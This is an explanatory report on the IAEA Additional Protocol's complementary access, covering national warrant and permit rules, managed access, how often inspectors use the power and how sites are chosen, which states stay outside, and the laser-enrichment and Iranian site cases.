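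The Act directs judges to issue a warrant "promptly" once they have a proper affidavit. Hirsch, discussing the same instruction in a 2003 draft of the law, called it an aspiration that judges need not follow, and thought getting a warrant within 24 hours might be difficult. For visits at two hours' notice or less, which are possible only on nuclear sites, the Act allows entry without consent or a warrant if this is consistent with the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

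The right to withhold consent seems to conflict with another section of the Act, which makes it unlawful to wilfully refuse, delay or impede an authorised visit. The two are compatible if a refusal becomes an offence only once the government has a warrant or other legal authority to enter. The Act sets a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation and counts each further day of obstruction as a new violation. eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* gives a current maximum of $39,106, so ten days of obstruction could cost $391,060. A court can also order the company to comply, and offenders face up to five years in prison. A company accused of a violation can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and appeal to a federal court, but inspectors may miss what they came to see long before those proceedings end.

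Inspectors may rarely need the warrant procedure. Hirsch reports that by 2004 inspectors enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also provides for inspections of private industry, had made hundreds of visits to American companies, and only one operator had refused consent. This suggests that most firms would consent to IAEA inspections too, although the companies no doubt knew that a warrant could follow if they refused.

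### What the United States keeps out

As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States accepted the Protocol voluntarily, and it kept the right to exclude any activity, place or information of "direct national security significance". Its diplomats told the IAEA in a 2002 letter that the United States alone would decide when to use this exclusion, that its decisions could not be challenged, and that it expected to use the exclusion fully and repeatedly. Congress later wrote into the Act that the United States would follow the letter's principles. According to Hirsch, the head of the agency that runs the American nuclear weapons complex assured senators that the exclusion was "not a national inconvenience exception".

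The exclusion affects private companies mainly by limiting environmental sampling. Under the U.S. Code, inspectors may take samples at an American location only if the President has first reported to Congress that the sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect undeclared nuclear activities in a country without nuclear weapons. The President must also find that the sampling would not expose anything of direct national security significance. Under the Act, sampling done to set a good example for other countries does not count as necessary.

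This gives the IAEA almost no access to undeclared American workshops. Inspectors at an undeclared location must begin with environmental samples, and in the United States they can't take any without the President's report. The Bureau's rules also allow visits to places outside the declaration only where the U.S. Government agrees. The American system is therefore a good example of how a government can admit inspectors to a reluctant company, but it offers little guidance on how inspectors might search for something hidden.

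States without nuclear weapons have no such exclusion. Kerr and Nikitin (2017), in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, note that the IAEA may enter even military facilities under both the basic agreement and the Protocol. A defence contractor in one of these states can ask its government to limit what inspectors see, but the government can't invoke national security to exclude the building from inspection.

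### Permits in Australia

Australia regulates companies as soon as they acquire sensitive nuclear material, equipment or information. The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987*, as it stood in December 2015, makes it an offence to possess nuclear material or an "associated item" without a permit. Associated items include equipment that is specially designed or suited for nuclear activities and belongs to a class the minister has declared. They also include non-public documents on how to design, build or run enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants. An engineering firm can therefore need a permit to hold a set of drawings before it handles any uranium.

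Permits can carry conditions, and breaching a condition is an offence. The Act provides separately for inspections by Australian and IAEA inspectors, and makes it an offence to obstruct an IAEA inspector. It also gives officials powers to search for evidence of offences and lets them obtain warrants by telephone, which would help if they had only a day.

Officials keep a register of permit holders, so they know whom to call when the IAEA asks about a company, and the company has already dealt with a nuclear regulator. An American firm making the same parts may have had no contact with one beyond an annual form. But a permit system will miss work that needs no controlled item. A group designing an enrichment process entirely from published papers might hold nothing that required a permit at first, because the definition of associated technology excludes information lawfully available to the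 public. The government would need some other way to learn of the group's work to declare it.

### Shared duties in the European Union

In the European Union, national governments and Euratom divide responsibility for visits much as they divide the declarations. Under the Protocol published by the Centre for International Law, the German government alone handles a visit to a rotor-tube factory on a German industrial estate. If the same factory is inside the boundary of an enrichment plant, the IAEA must also notify Euratom, whose inspectors may accompany the IAEA's.

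Euratom receives notice of a visit to an undeclared location only "where nuclear material is involved". The IAEA may not know in advance whether any is involved, since it often visits a building to find out whether it has held nuclear material.

Euratom can also reject a proposed inspector for all the member states within three months of hearing that the IAEA's Board has approved the appointment. But only a state can request managed access, so a company worried about its trade secrets has to persuade its national government to request it, even on a site where Euratom is closely involved.

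The European Protocol has no warrant procedure and sets no fines. Each country must supply its own, so a Finnish company and an Italian one may have the same reporting duties but quite different rights when inspectors arrive. The shared system was also slow to start. Sweden ratified the Protocol in 2000 but did not apply it until April 2004, when every member state and the European Commission had ratified it, according to the Swedish regulator's foreword to Rockwood's study.

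### Managed access, step by step

When a state asks for managed access under Article 7, the IAEA must arrange with it to limit what inspectors see or record. The state may say in its declaration that a certain building will need such limits, which avoids arguing about them during the visit. If it doesn't, it can still ask for them when it receives notice of a visit.

The company cannot make the request itself, but only it knows where its secrets are, so the Bureau leaves it to the owner, in the first instance, to identify what is confidential. The company can also ask the U.S. Government to negotiate a standing arrangement with the IAEA for its premises. The company may help prepare for these talks and observe them where practicable, and it keeps its right to withhold consent to a particular visit even with an arrangement in place.

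Once the notice arrives, staff and any advance team decide what needs protecting. American officials, called the Host Team, may clear sensitive papers out of offices and cover equipment or displays. Hirsch also lists switching off computers as a likely measure. When the inspectors arrive, the company may use its one-hour briefing to propose an access plan. The leader of the Host Team consults the company and then decides which areas the inspectors may see, so the route can avoid a production line unrelated to their question.

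Paper records get extra protection. Inspectors may not normally read a company's financial, pricing, personnel, patent, sales or marketing data, but they may see production and shipment figures if relevant. Research data are also protected unless the company included them in certain reports to the Bureau. The Host Team's leader can open the protected records after hearing from the company, if doing so is both appropriate and necessary for the visit. Inspectors may not take away a document, photograph or sample without the Host Team's consent.

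Article 7 limits all of this. Managed access must not prevent the IAEA from carrying out the activities it needs to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear work at the location, or to resolve the question that brought it there. Suppose a factory makes both rotor tubes and aircraft parts, and the IAEA wants to know whether it has more tube-making machines than its production figures suggest. The company can cover the aircraft parts and the settings on every control panel, but it can't cover the machines and refuse to say what they make.

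Between those extremes, the inspectors and their hosts have to bargain. If the covers stop the inspectors from meeting their aims, the American rules require the Host Team to make every reasonable effort to find another way, perhaps by letting them measure a machine without seeing it run. Article 7 names nobody to decide whether a restriction went too far. The IAEA's main leverage is that it can leave its question unresolved, which a government hoping for a clean finding will want to avoid.

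### What happens to the information afterwards

Because inspectors may still learn secrets despite covers and planned routes, Article 15 obliges the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against the disclosure of commercial, technological and industrial secrets. The regime must include rules on handling confidential information, confidentiality terms in staff contracts and procedures for dealing with alleged breaches. The Board of Governors approves the regime and reviews it periodically. Article 14 also requires commercial sensitivity to be taken into account when data is sent from a site to the IAEA's headquarters.

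Governments hold much of the same information, and a competitor might find it easier to request from them. The US Act exempts anything the government acquires under the Protocol from disclosure under freedom-of-information law. Australia's Act has a section on keeping reports confidential.

When the U.S. Senate approved the Protocol in 2004, it set a condition covering leaks by IAEA staff. If the President finds that an IAEA employee has wilfully disclosed confidential business information and caused a financial loss, the President must tell Congress within 30 days. Hirsch's account of the Senate's conditions mentions no actual case, but this is weak evidence of good security. Only 61 states had the Protocol in force at the time, and the United States was not yet among them. A company would also struggle to prove that a rival had learned a process from an inspector rather than a former employee,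 so leaks could go undocumented. Article 15 does not provide compensation for a company that loses a secret.

### Objections from companies and universities

Companies' fear of losing trade secrets predates the Protocol. In the 1960s, industrial countries without nuclear weapons worried that IAEA inspectors would expose their firms' secrets while American firms escaped inspection, so the United States offered in 1967 to open its own civil plants. In the 1990s, according to Hirsch, Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted American proposals for a stronger protocol because it would not apply in the United States, until President Clinton promised to apply the new measures there as fully as possible. That settled the diplomatic dispute, but the national security exclusion and the limits on sampling still leave American companies less exposed than German or Japanese ones.

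American industry raised few objections. An early Commerce Department notice drew two comments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, said its members expected no significant burden, and the uranium enrichment company USEC thought it too early to judge the effect on its confidential information. When the Bureau proposed its detailed rules in 2008, the only respondent worried that reports might reveal the internal components of enrichment equipment, and that the rules had no clear standard for what was confidential and did not explain how managed access would work.

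The Bureau answered that owners would identify their own confidential information and that officials would fit protective measures to each location. On the last point, it said the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was responsible for the respondent's site and that the respondent should ask the Commission. The reply is reasonable for a large company whose security department can immediately say what to cover. A twenty-person start-up might spend most of its four hours learning about the IAEA. The Bureau spares companies paperwork by not requiring them to prepare a managed-access plan in advance, but as a result the least experienced firms have the most to do in a day.

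Cost is a smaller problem, at least by the Bureau's 2008 estimates, which work out at about $750 a year in reporting costs for each location or site. The Bureau estimated that a visit would take about 576 hours of staff time, or more than 14 working weeks for one person, and cost $16,035. That figure looks low, because the same hours would cost about $25,700 at the hourly rate the Bureau used for reporting. An established manufacturer could absorb either amount, but a small laboratory would notice the lost time.

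Governments told Rockwood that the Protocol's benefits outweighed the difficulties, and almost all of them reported fewer IAEA inspections and other visits as a result. That reduction benefits reactors and fuel plants, which the IAEA already inspected routinely. A graphite factory had no IAEA inspections before, so the Protocol gives its owner new duties without reducing inspections. The survey covered only states and Euratom, so it doesn't show whether such owners would also think the benefits outweighed the difficulties.

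A company may also object to being searched when nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. The Protocol partly meets this objection for private premises outside a nuclear site, because the IAEA needs a question or inconsistency before it can ask to enter a factory or laboratory. But that question can be about the government's honesty rather than the company's, so a blameless firm may still have to admit inspectors. American law adds a judge's review if the company withholds consent. Congress also sought to keep IAEA visits from turning into general inspections of the business, so the U.S. Code bars staff of the federal environmental, mine-safety and workplace-safety agencies from taking part in visits to private premises.

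Universities could raise a different objection, that inspectors and reporting duties interfere with academic freedom. The Protocol gives the IAEA no power to approve research, stop it or prevent its publication. It excludes basic science, and governments must supply only a general description and the location of the work it does cover. A researcher might still avoid a topic to escape the paperwork and the chance of a visit, and this effect would be hard to measure.

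National laws can go further than the Protocol does. Australia's Act makes unauthorised communication of information an offence and sets up a system for authorising people to communicate it. A physicist with unpublished results on enrichment has more reason to worry about rules like these than about an IAEA inspector, who may ask what a laser is for but cannot stop anyone from publishing research.

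## How often is the power used, and where?

Complementary access makes up about 5% of the IAEA's field verification activities. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives the figures for 2017 and 2018. The IAEA reported 149 visits for 2019.

| Year | Complementary accesses | All field verifications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 140 | 2,843 | 4.9% |
| 2018 | 183 | 3,011 | 6.1% |
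| 2019 | 149 | Almost 3,000 | About 5% |

The number of visits shows no clear trend over these years. It rose 31% in 2018 and fell 19% in 2019, while total fieldwork changed much less. The number is small enough that a few unresolved questions in two or three countries could explain both changes.

For later years, the IAEA's *Annual Report 2024* gives a single yearly total for all field verification activities, 3,136 in 2023 and 3,155 in 2024. If complementary access kept its 2017–2019 share, there were an estimated 155 to 190 visits in 2024. Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021, which ended complementary access there and may have lowered the number. But the Agency also had more countries to visit, since 143 states had a Protocol in force by the end of 2024, up from 132 in 2017.

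The IAEA made 183 complementary access visits in 2018, when 134 states were under the Protocol, an average of about 1.4 per state. Countries with large nuclear industries get far more, so many of the others probably get none in a typical year.

### Which places inspectors visit

The IAEA publishes little about how it divides its visits among nuclear sites, mines, universities and manufacturers. National regulators sometimes publish more, and Japan's figures are especially useful because the IAEA does more inspection there than in any other country. Japan accounts for over 20% of the IAEA's inspection person-days, according to the regulator's slides for its *Operators' Liaison Meeting on Safeguards Implementation* (2026).

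Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority recorded 25 complementary accesses in 2024 and 28 in 2023 (*Results of Safeguards Activities in Japan in 2024*, 2025). Its staff spent 34 person-days on the 2024 visits, so a typical visit probably took one Japanese official one day. By comparison, Japanese inspectors spent 1,912 person-days on safeguards inspections that year.

If the worldwide total was between 155 and 190, Japan hosted about 13% to 16% of complementary accesses, less than its share of inspection effort. This may be because routine inspection depends on how much nuclear material a country has, and Japan has a great deal, while complementary access depends on questions about what else the country might be doing. The comparison is rough because the Japanese count leaves out visits handled by the foreign ministry, and including them could close the gap.

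The Authority doesn't break down the 25 visits by type of place, but its records show how many places a national regulator has to keep track of. In 2024, Japan had 2,164 registered users of internationally controlled nuclear material and equipment, of which 1,866 used nuclear material for non-nuclear purposes. The combined holdings of those 1,866 were less than half a tonne each of natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium. Since 2020, the Authority has also carried out inspections without the IAEA, including 11 in 2024, mainly to keep smaller holders' accounts in order.

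Private manufacturers probably receive only a small minority of visits, because the IAEA needs a question to resolve before it can visit an off-site factory or laboratory, but doesn't need one to visit a nuclear site or a mine. Visits to undeclared locations are probably rarer still. The best known are those to three locations in Iran in 2019 and 2020.

Complementary access has also coincided with a reduction in other visits, which governments described in Rockwood's survey. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), 70 states with the broader conclusion were under the lighter regime, known as "integrated safeguards", for all or part of 2023.

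### How the IAEA chooses a place

The IAEA has a state evaluation group for each country, a team of safeguards staff who bring together everything the Agency knows about that country. The group compares the state's declarations and accounting reports with what inspectors have seen in the field. It also uses open sources, such as scientific articles and company websites, and information from third parties, which can include other governments. Export reports are useful because the seller's government files them, so they can reveal a purchase that the buying state wants to hide.

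The IAEA can also check sites by satellite without anyone's permission. It acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023. If an analyst noticed a new building on a nuclear site that was missing from the state's map, for example, the Agency could ask the government about it. If the government said the building was a canteen, inspectors could check during their next inspection.

Comparisons like these produce specific questions. The IAEA also plans some visits when it has no specific question, using a method called acquisition path analysis. A path is a series of steps by which a state could obtain material for a nuclear weapon. Some steps might take place at declared plants and others at hidden ones. The IAEA finished revising this method in 2023 and completed the internal procedure for using it in 2024. It works as follows:

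1. Analysts list the plausible paths for a state and estimate how long each would take. For hidden plants they use a model facility with standard processing times, which experts from 13 states and the European Commission helped to define.
2. They classify each path as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five years or more).
3. They set a goal for how well the Agency should cover each path. Short paths and paths that use sensitive material, such as separated plutonium, get higher goals.
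4. They turn these goals into a performance target for detecting each step.
5. The state evaluation group chooses the inspections, visits and desk research that will meet the targets, and decides how often to do them.

Senior managers and a departmental committee review the resulting plan before the head of the Department of Safeguards approves it. Steps that would take place at undeclared plants are the hardest to cover. For these, the Agency relies on analysis at headquarters and on complementary access, which it relies on more than any other kind of fieldwork.

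A hypothetical country has a research reactor and a good university chemistry department, but no declared plant for separating plutonium. One path would be to irradiate extra uranium in the reactor, separate the plutonium in hidden hot cells and turn it into metal. If analysts think this would take 18 months, it counts as a near-term path and gets a high coverage goal. Inspectors can look for misuse of the reactor during ordinary inspections. To cover the separation step, the group might plan a complementary access to the chemistry building on the reactor site and ask analysts to watch for purchases of shielding windows and remote manipulators.

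Suppose a private company on an industrial estate makes hot cells. The path analysis makes the company more interesting to the Agency, but inspectors would still need a question or inconsistency before they could enter. The Agency can use the analysis to decide which declarations to read most carefully, and that reading may raise a question. The IAEA says the revised procedure changes nobody's rights or obligations, which must be legally correct, since an internal procedure can't amend a treaty.

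There is reason to be cautious about how much the new procedure will improve the search for hidden plants. By mid-2025 the Agency had applied it to 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. It was still adapting the procedure for states without a Protocol and for states where it has yet to satisfy itself about undeclared activities. The Agency does have older plans for many of these states, but it began using the most careful version of its method in the countries that worried it least. It had sensible reasons for this order, since those countries give it the most information and the widest choice of measures.

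The other reason is money. The IAEA wanted the revised procedure to fit within the Safeguards Department's existing resources, and the planned number of field activities stayed the same or fell for almost all the states concerned, with a limited increase for a few. The Agency spent €161.8 million from its regular budget on verification in 2023, plus €28.4 million in extra contributions, and complains that its funding has not kept pace with the material and plants it has to check. Better planning can choose better places for the same number of visits, but it can't do much if there are too few inspectors to follow up all the good questions.

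### From notice to report

The earlier examples were visits prompted by a discrepancy. Planned visits are more typical, and on a nuclear site they can be very quick.

Suppose the chemistry building above is on the university's reactor site, and the IAEA's plan for the year includes a complementary access there. In February, two inspectors arrive to check the reactor's fuel. At 10 a.m. they give the national official accompanying them written notice of access to the chemistry building. The official calls the laboratory head, who has two hours to find keys, warn students and decide whether anything needs covering.

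The inspectors enter at noon to check whether the government's description of the building is still accurate. The declaration mentions two fume cupboards and a store for radioactive sources, so a row of new shielded cells would be easy to notice. The inspectors take radiation readings and wipe a few surfaces for samples, including a bench and the inside of a cupboard. They ask what the laboratory does and leave by mid-afternoon.

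The samples take much longer. The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and at the end of 2024 it could also use 26 qualified laboratories in member states. It collected 633 environmental samples that year across all its field activities, which led to the analysis of 1,240 subsamples, about two per sample. Using more than one laboratory makes it less likely that a single mistake will produce a false alarm. Scientists at one of the national laboratories, in Japan, analysed 44 environmental samples for the Agency that year.

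The Agency has to tell the government within sixty days what its inspectors did. If the wipes contain only traces of the natural uranium that the university has declared, the visit raises no new questions. The state evaluation group adds the result to the file it uses when it considers whether the state can keep the broader conclusion. The Agency publishes each year's conclusions the following June, so the government would wait about sixteen months for the public result of a February visit.

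If the wipes from the routine visit contain particles of separated plutonium, the government has to explain them. There may be an innocent explanation, such as old equipment bought from another laboratory. If the government's answer doesn't resolve the inconsistency, the Agency could have grounds for visits well beyond the reactor site.

### Why random visits would find little

A visit that inspectors choose according to a plan can find something unexpected because a nuclear site has a limited number of buildings. If a site has 20 buildings and inspectors choose three at random, they have a 15% chance of entering any particular one. A government using one of them for secret work would have to take that risk seriously, especially if the inspectors came back every year.

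The odds are much worse across a whole country. Suppose there are 10,000 buildings that could hold a small enrichment plant, and one of them does. Inspectors who chose 150 at random would have a 1.5% chance of reaching it. If they visited 150 a year and never went to the same building twice, they would have a 15% chance of reaching it within ten years. Even this assumes that the plant does not move and that the inspectors recognise it.

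Inspectors would need 5,000 visits to have an even chance of reaching the plant in one year, which is more than one and a half times the number of field activities the IAEA carried out in 2024. The average activity that year took 4.7 days in the field, including travel and rest, so 5,000 visits would take about 23,000 days, compared with the Agency's actual total of 14,777. All of that time would go toward finding one plant in one country. The calculation also leaves out a legal limit, since the Agency can't use the Protocol to enter a building just because a computer picked it.

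Narrowing the search improves the odds far more than adding visits does. Suppose analysts use export records and satellite pictures to narrow the search to 50 buildings, and are 60% confident the plant is among them. Ten random visits from this list would have a 12% chance of reaching the plant (0.6 × 10/50), compared with 0.1% for ten from the full 10,000. Inspectors could also visit all 50, for a 60% chance of finding it.

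North Korea illustrates how much the IAEA can learn about a site without entering it. The IAEA has carried out no verification there since April 2009. From outside, it reported that a new annex to the enrichment plant at Yongbyon, built between September 2021 and May 2022, had increased the plant's floor area by about a third. In late 2023 it saw a strong flow of water from a new reactor's cooling system. By December there were indications that the water was warm, which suggested that the reactor had started up. But the IAEA can't confirm what is happening inside either building without going in.

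Inspectors therefore use most of their access to confirm or rule out what somebody has already noticed. Environmental samples are the main exception because they can reveal work that nobody suspected, but inspectors still have to be in a contaminated place to collect them. A government may also hesitate to start secret work if it knows inspectors could ask to see the building. This deterrent effect is real but hard to measure, and is likely to be strongest on declared sites, where inspectors can visit without first having a question to resolve.

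### Which states stay outside, and why

The Protocol gives the Agency these powers only in countries that have accepted it. At the end of 2023, the states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Protocol in force included Algeria, Argentina, Belarus, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Malaysia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia and Syria. Argentina, Brazil and Iran have both power reactors and enrichment technology. Belarus runs power reactors and Egypt is building them. Pakistan and Israel, which are outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, have no Protocol either.

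Since then, the gap among countries with large programmes has barely changed. The number of states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol rose from 136 at the end of 2023 to 138 in the Agency's results for 2025, as summarised by the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026). The additions were Timor-Leste and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

Some governments have signed the Protocol without bringing it into force. At the end of 2025 these included Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia, which signed in 2005, and Algeria, which signed in 2018. The delay can reflect a shortage of officials and lawyers as easily as a change of mind. Other governments object to the Protocol itself, or to accepting it now.

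Brazil and Argentina have the strongest case for offering an alternative. Since 1991 they have run a joint agency, ABACC, in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The inspectors have good reason to look carefully, because the two countries once suspected each other of wanting nuclear weapons. The IAEA also verifies both countries' nuclear material, under an agreement it shares with ABACC.

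Brazil also objects on grounds of fairness. It gave up nuclear weapons under a treaty that commits the nuclear-weapon states to negotiate towards disarmament, and its 2008 National Defence Strategy ruled out accepting further restrictions until those states had made progress. It also wants to protect its own enrichment centrifuge design and its project to build a nuclear-powered submarine.

The fairness argument is politically strong. The nuclear-weapon states have accepted only the Protocol measures they chose, and they still have their weapons. But refusing the Protocol reduces what the IAEA can know about Brazil without removing any warheads elsewhere. Managed access is meant to protect secrets, though a company or navy with a valuable design may not want to rely on it. Brazil's submarine doesn't seem to be an obstacle in itself, since Australia is also discussing arrangements for naval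 reactors with the IAEA and has had a Protocol in force since December 1997.

ABACC addresses doubts about declared material better than doubts about hidden plants. The shared agreement covers all nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil, and an inspector from the other country may hear things that the IAEA doesn't. But the agreement doesn't give the IAEA the declarations about research and manufacturing, or the access to the sites where they happen, that the Additional Protocol provides.

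**Egypt** has long objected, mainly on the grounds that it should not have to accept stricter inspection while its neighbour Israel accepts so little. This is a reasonable complaint about the treaty system and doesn't imply that Egypt has anything to hide. But the policy has achieved little so far, since Israel remains outside the Treaty and the IAEA has fewer ways to reassure Egypt's other neighbours.

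**Iran** has treated the Protocol as part of a bargain. It first stopped applying the Protocol after the IAEA's Board reported it to the UN Security Council. It resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped again after the United States left the deal and restored sanctions. Iran says it offered extra access in return for benefits it did not receive. The opposing view is that the IAEA needed access whether or not others kept the deal, because it had unanswered questions about Iran's past work.

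Until the end of 2024, **Saudi Arabia** had an old form of small quantities protocol, which suspended most of the inspection procedures in its basic agreement. It has since given up that protocol, so the IAEA can now carry out ordinary inspections there. Saudi Arabia would still have to accept the Additional Protocol separately before the IAEA could use complementary access.

A disagreement about what the Treaty requires underlies these national arguments. The European Union describes the comprehensive agreement and the Protocol together as the current verification standard, and calls the Protocol indispensable. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(4) Cooperation with the IAEA*, 19 of the countries surveyed regard the Protocol as an integral part of the safeguards system. All 19, including Japan, Germany, Indonesia, Mexico and the United States, have one in force.

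The Protocol is voluntary, so states break no rule by declining to sign it. In a country with only the basic agreement, the IAEA can still look for signs of undeclared work using satellite images, open sources and some environmental sampling, and it would report what it found. But if it finds nothing, it can't give credible assurance that no undeclared work exists.

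## What has it uncovered, and what happens when a state refuses?

In the best-documented cases, inspectors found traces of secret nuclear work that had already ended. South Korea admitted its experiments before inspectors discovered them. Iran cleaned up several places before it let inspectors take samples, but inspectors still found uranium particles at all but one of them. When Iran refused access to two places in 2020, the IAEA could report the refusal and keep asking, but it could not force its way in.

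### South Korea's laser experiments

South Korea signed the Protocol in June 1999 and brought it into force on 19 February 2004, according to the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement of 31 October 1975* (2004). The government had 180 days, until 17 August, to submit its first declarations. On 23 August, while discussing those declarations with the Agency, it disclosed that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium at a nuclear site in 2000. The government said the scientists had done this without its knowledge, the IAEA (2004) announced.

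The scientists worked at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a state body. Their method turns uranium into vapour and uses finely tuned lasers to knock electrons off the uranium-235 atoms, so that an electric field can pull those atoms out.

Outsiders could already learn from publications that KAERI had the ability to enrich uranium, but not that it had done so. The Nautilus Institute's *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, a survey of the open literature, describes laser research involving KAERI, private industry and academia. It includes one commentator's view that anyone who could separate isotopes of ytterbium, a harmless metal, could change the laser frequency and use the same equipment on uranium.

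KAERI seems to have confessed because it expected inspectors to find out. According to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*, KAERI worried that it would struggle to keep the experiments secret once the Protocol was in force, and environmental samples from its site would probably have revealed them. KAERI told the science ministry in late June 2004. The Nautilus Institute says the ministry reported to the IAEA on 17 August, while the IAEA gives the date as 23 August. Since 17 August was the deadline for the declarations, the two dates may refer to different steps in the same disclosure.

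Inspectors arrived a week after the date the Agency gives for the disclosure. The IAEA (2004) told its Board that the team visited KAERI's site between 30 August and 4 September, and also went to the manufacturers of the laser components. Few published accounts of IAEA investigations describe visits to manufacturers. To trace the uranium, inspectors visited a chemical plant in Ulsan and the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. South Korea was cooperating, so the Agency may not have needed to invoke the Protocol at each place.

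The experiments had produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. Dawn's *South Korea made near bomb grade uranium*, a Reuters story, gives an average enrichment of about 10% over ten experiments, with a small amount reaching 77%. At that average, the uranium contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kilograms in a significant quantity. The government also had to explain work from the 1980s. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *South Korea violated NPT over AVLIS research*, one uranium conversion activity took place at three undeclared facilities.

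In November 2004 the chair of the IAEA Board called South Korea's failure to report the experiments "of serious concern". But the Board noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and did not refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Agency later drew the broader conclusion for South Korea.

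South Korea had broken its basic safeguards agreement, which required it to report any enriched uranium. The Protocol added a deadline for the government to describe its laser research, and the prospect that inspectors would then swab the laboratory. The timing of the confession and KAERI's reported fears both suggest that this prospect helped prompt the confession once inspection was close. But the government had signed the Protocol a year before the experiments, and that didn't stop the scientists from carrying them out.

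### Kalaye Electric

Iran's case began before the country accepted the Protocol. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. It also named Kalaye Electric, a company in Tehran, as a front for the programme. When IAEA officials came to Iran in February 2003, the government said the company's workshop had made centrifuge parts but had never tested centrifuges with uranium.

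The Agency had good reason to check this but no right of complementary access. Iran argued that without the Protocol it did not have to open a workshop that held no declared nuclear material. The Agency could have demanded a special inspection, as it had in North Korea in 1993, but negotiated a voluntary visit instead.

Inspectors entered part of the workshop in March and the rest in May, but Iran did not let them take environmental samples until August. By then it had extensively refitted the premises, saying it was turning a storage building into a laboratory. The samples still contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium, which contradicted the claim that no uranium had been there.

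In October 2003 Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye Electric with 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use. Iran had previously told the Agency that this gas had leaked from its storage cylinders.

The highly enriched particles were less incriminating than they first looked. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the Agency later found that most of them matched material from Pakistan. A particle can therefore prove that enriched uranium touched a surface without showing who enriched it.

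Inspectors had no right to enter Kalaye Electric in Iran, and it took them six months of pressure to get samples there. The Protocol might have saved them most of that time. The case is often cited as an example of the Protocol's value, but Iran only signed the Protocol later, in December 2003, and then began to apply it voluntarily.

### Lavisan-Shian

Clean-up worked better at Lavisan-Shian, a former headquarters of Iran's nuclear weapons work in Tehran. The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group, published satellite images that showed Iran razing the site. The Agency used the group's study to request access and got it in June 2004, according to the group's own *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

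Iran was applying the Protocol by then, so the visit was a complementary access. But workers had levelled the ground and hauled away the rubble, which Iran would not let inspectors examine. According to Albright and colleagues, the clean-up was so thorough that inspectors could not do environmental sampling.

The Agency eventually assessed from other information that people at Lavisan-Shian had drilled and processed a disc of natural uranium metal in 2003. Albright and colleagues explain that the purpose was to make a small neutron source to start the chain reaction in a bomb. In 2021 the Agency decided that another visit would have no verification value. Iran had got rid of the physical evidence, but the Agency still learned roughly what Iran had done there.

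### Turquzabad

In early 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive on Iran's past weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran. Israel shared the material with the IAEA. That September its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was keeping nuclear equipment at another warehouse in the Turquzabad district.

Satellite images showed scraping and landscaping there from early November, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2024). Iran had never declared the site, so the Agency had to start with environmental samples under Article 5.c, which inspectors took in February 2019, about five months after the speech.

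The samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, slightly depleted uranium and low-enriched uranium. The low-enriched particles had a detectable amount of uranium-236, an isotope that forms almost entirely inside reactors. The Agency concluded that containers kept at Turquzabad had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both.

The IAEA also judged that some of the containers had been moved intact to an unknown location in 2018. Iran replied that it had dismantled every container on site, but did not provide the evidence it promised. The visit confirmed that something nuclear had been in the warehouse, but inspectors arrived too late to see the containers.

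### Varamin and Marivan

In July and August 2019, after a review of its information raised further questions, the Agency asked Iran about Lavisan-Shian and two more undeclared locations, later identified as Varamin and Marivan. Varamin appeared to have been a small plant for processing and converting uranium in the early 2000s. Iran might have tested conventional explosives at Marivan in 2003 in preparation for using neutron detectors.

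After months without an answer, the Agency requested access to Varamin and Marivan on 26 and 27 January 2020. Under the Protocol, inspectors could have arrived a day later. The IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) gives the sequence of what happened instead:

- On 27 January Iran said it was unable to provide access. The next day it wrote that it would not recognise allegations about past activities and did not consider itself obliged to answer them.
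- On 31 January the Agency reminded Iran of its duty to help at adjacent places or by other means. Iran had offered neither.
- Talks followed in February, April and May. On 21 May the Agency sent more detail about the basis for its questions.
- On 2 June Iran wrote that it was willing to meet the requests but still had legal concerns, and that the Agency should not call its position a "denial".

The Director General called it a denial anyway, in a report to the Board three days later. On 19 June the Board adopted a resolution calling on Iran to give prompt access to both places. China and Russia voted against it. In August the new Director General, Rafael Grossi, flew to Tehran, and Iran agreed to the visits. In return, the Agency said that, based on the information it had at the time, it had no further requests for access to undeclared places.

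Inspectors took samples at Varamin in August 2020, about seven months after the first notice. Iran had demolished most of the buildings there in 2004, but the samples still contained processed uranium particles consistent with conversion work. The Agency also found indications that containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad, but the work at Varamin could not account for all the kinds of particles in the Turquzabad warehouse.

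At Marivan, the delay gave Iran time to remove evidence. Clean-up started there in July 2019, the month the Agency began sending questions. Inspectors visited in 2020 and found uranium particles, but could not enter the control bunker at the explosives test area. Iran later demolished the bunker, according to Albright and colleagues.

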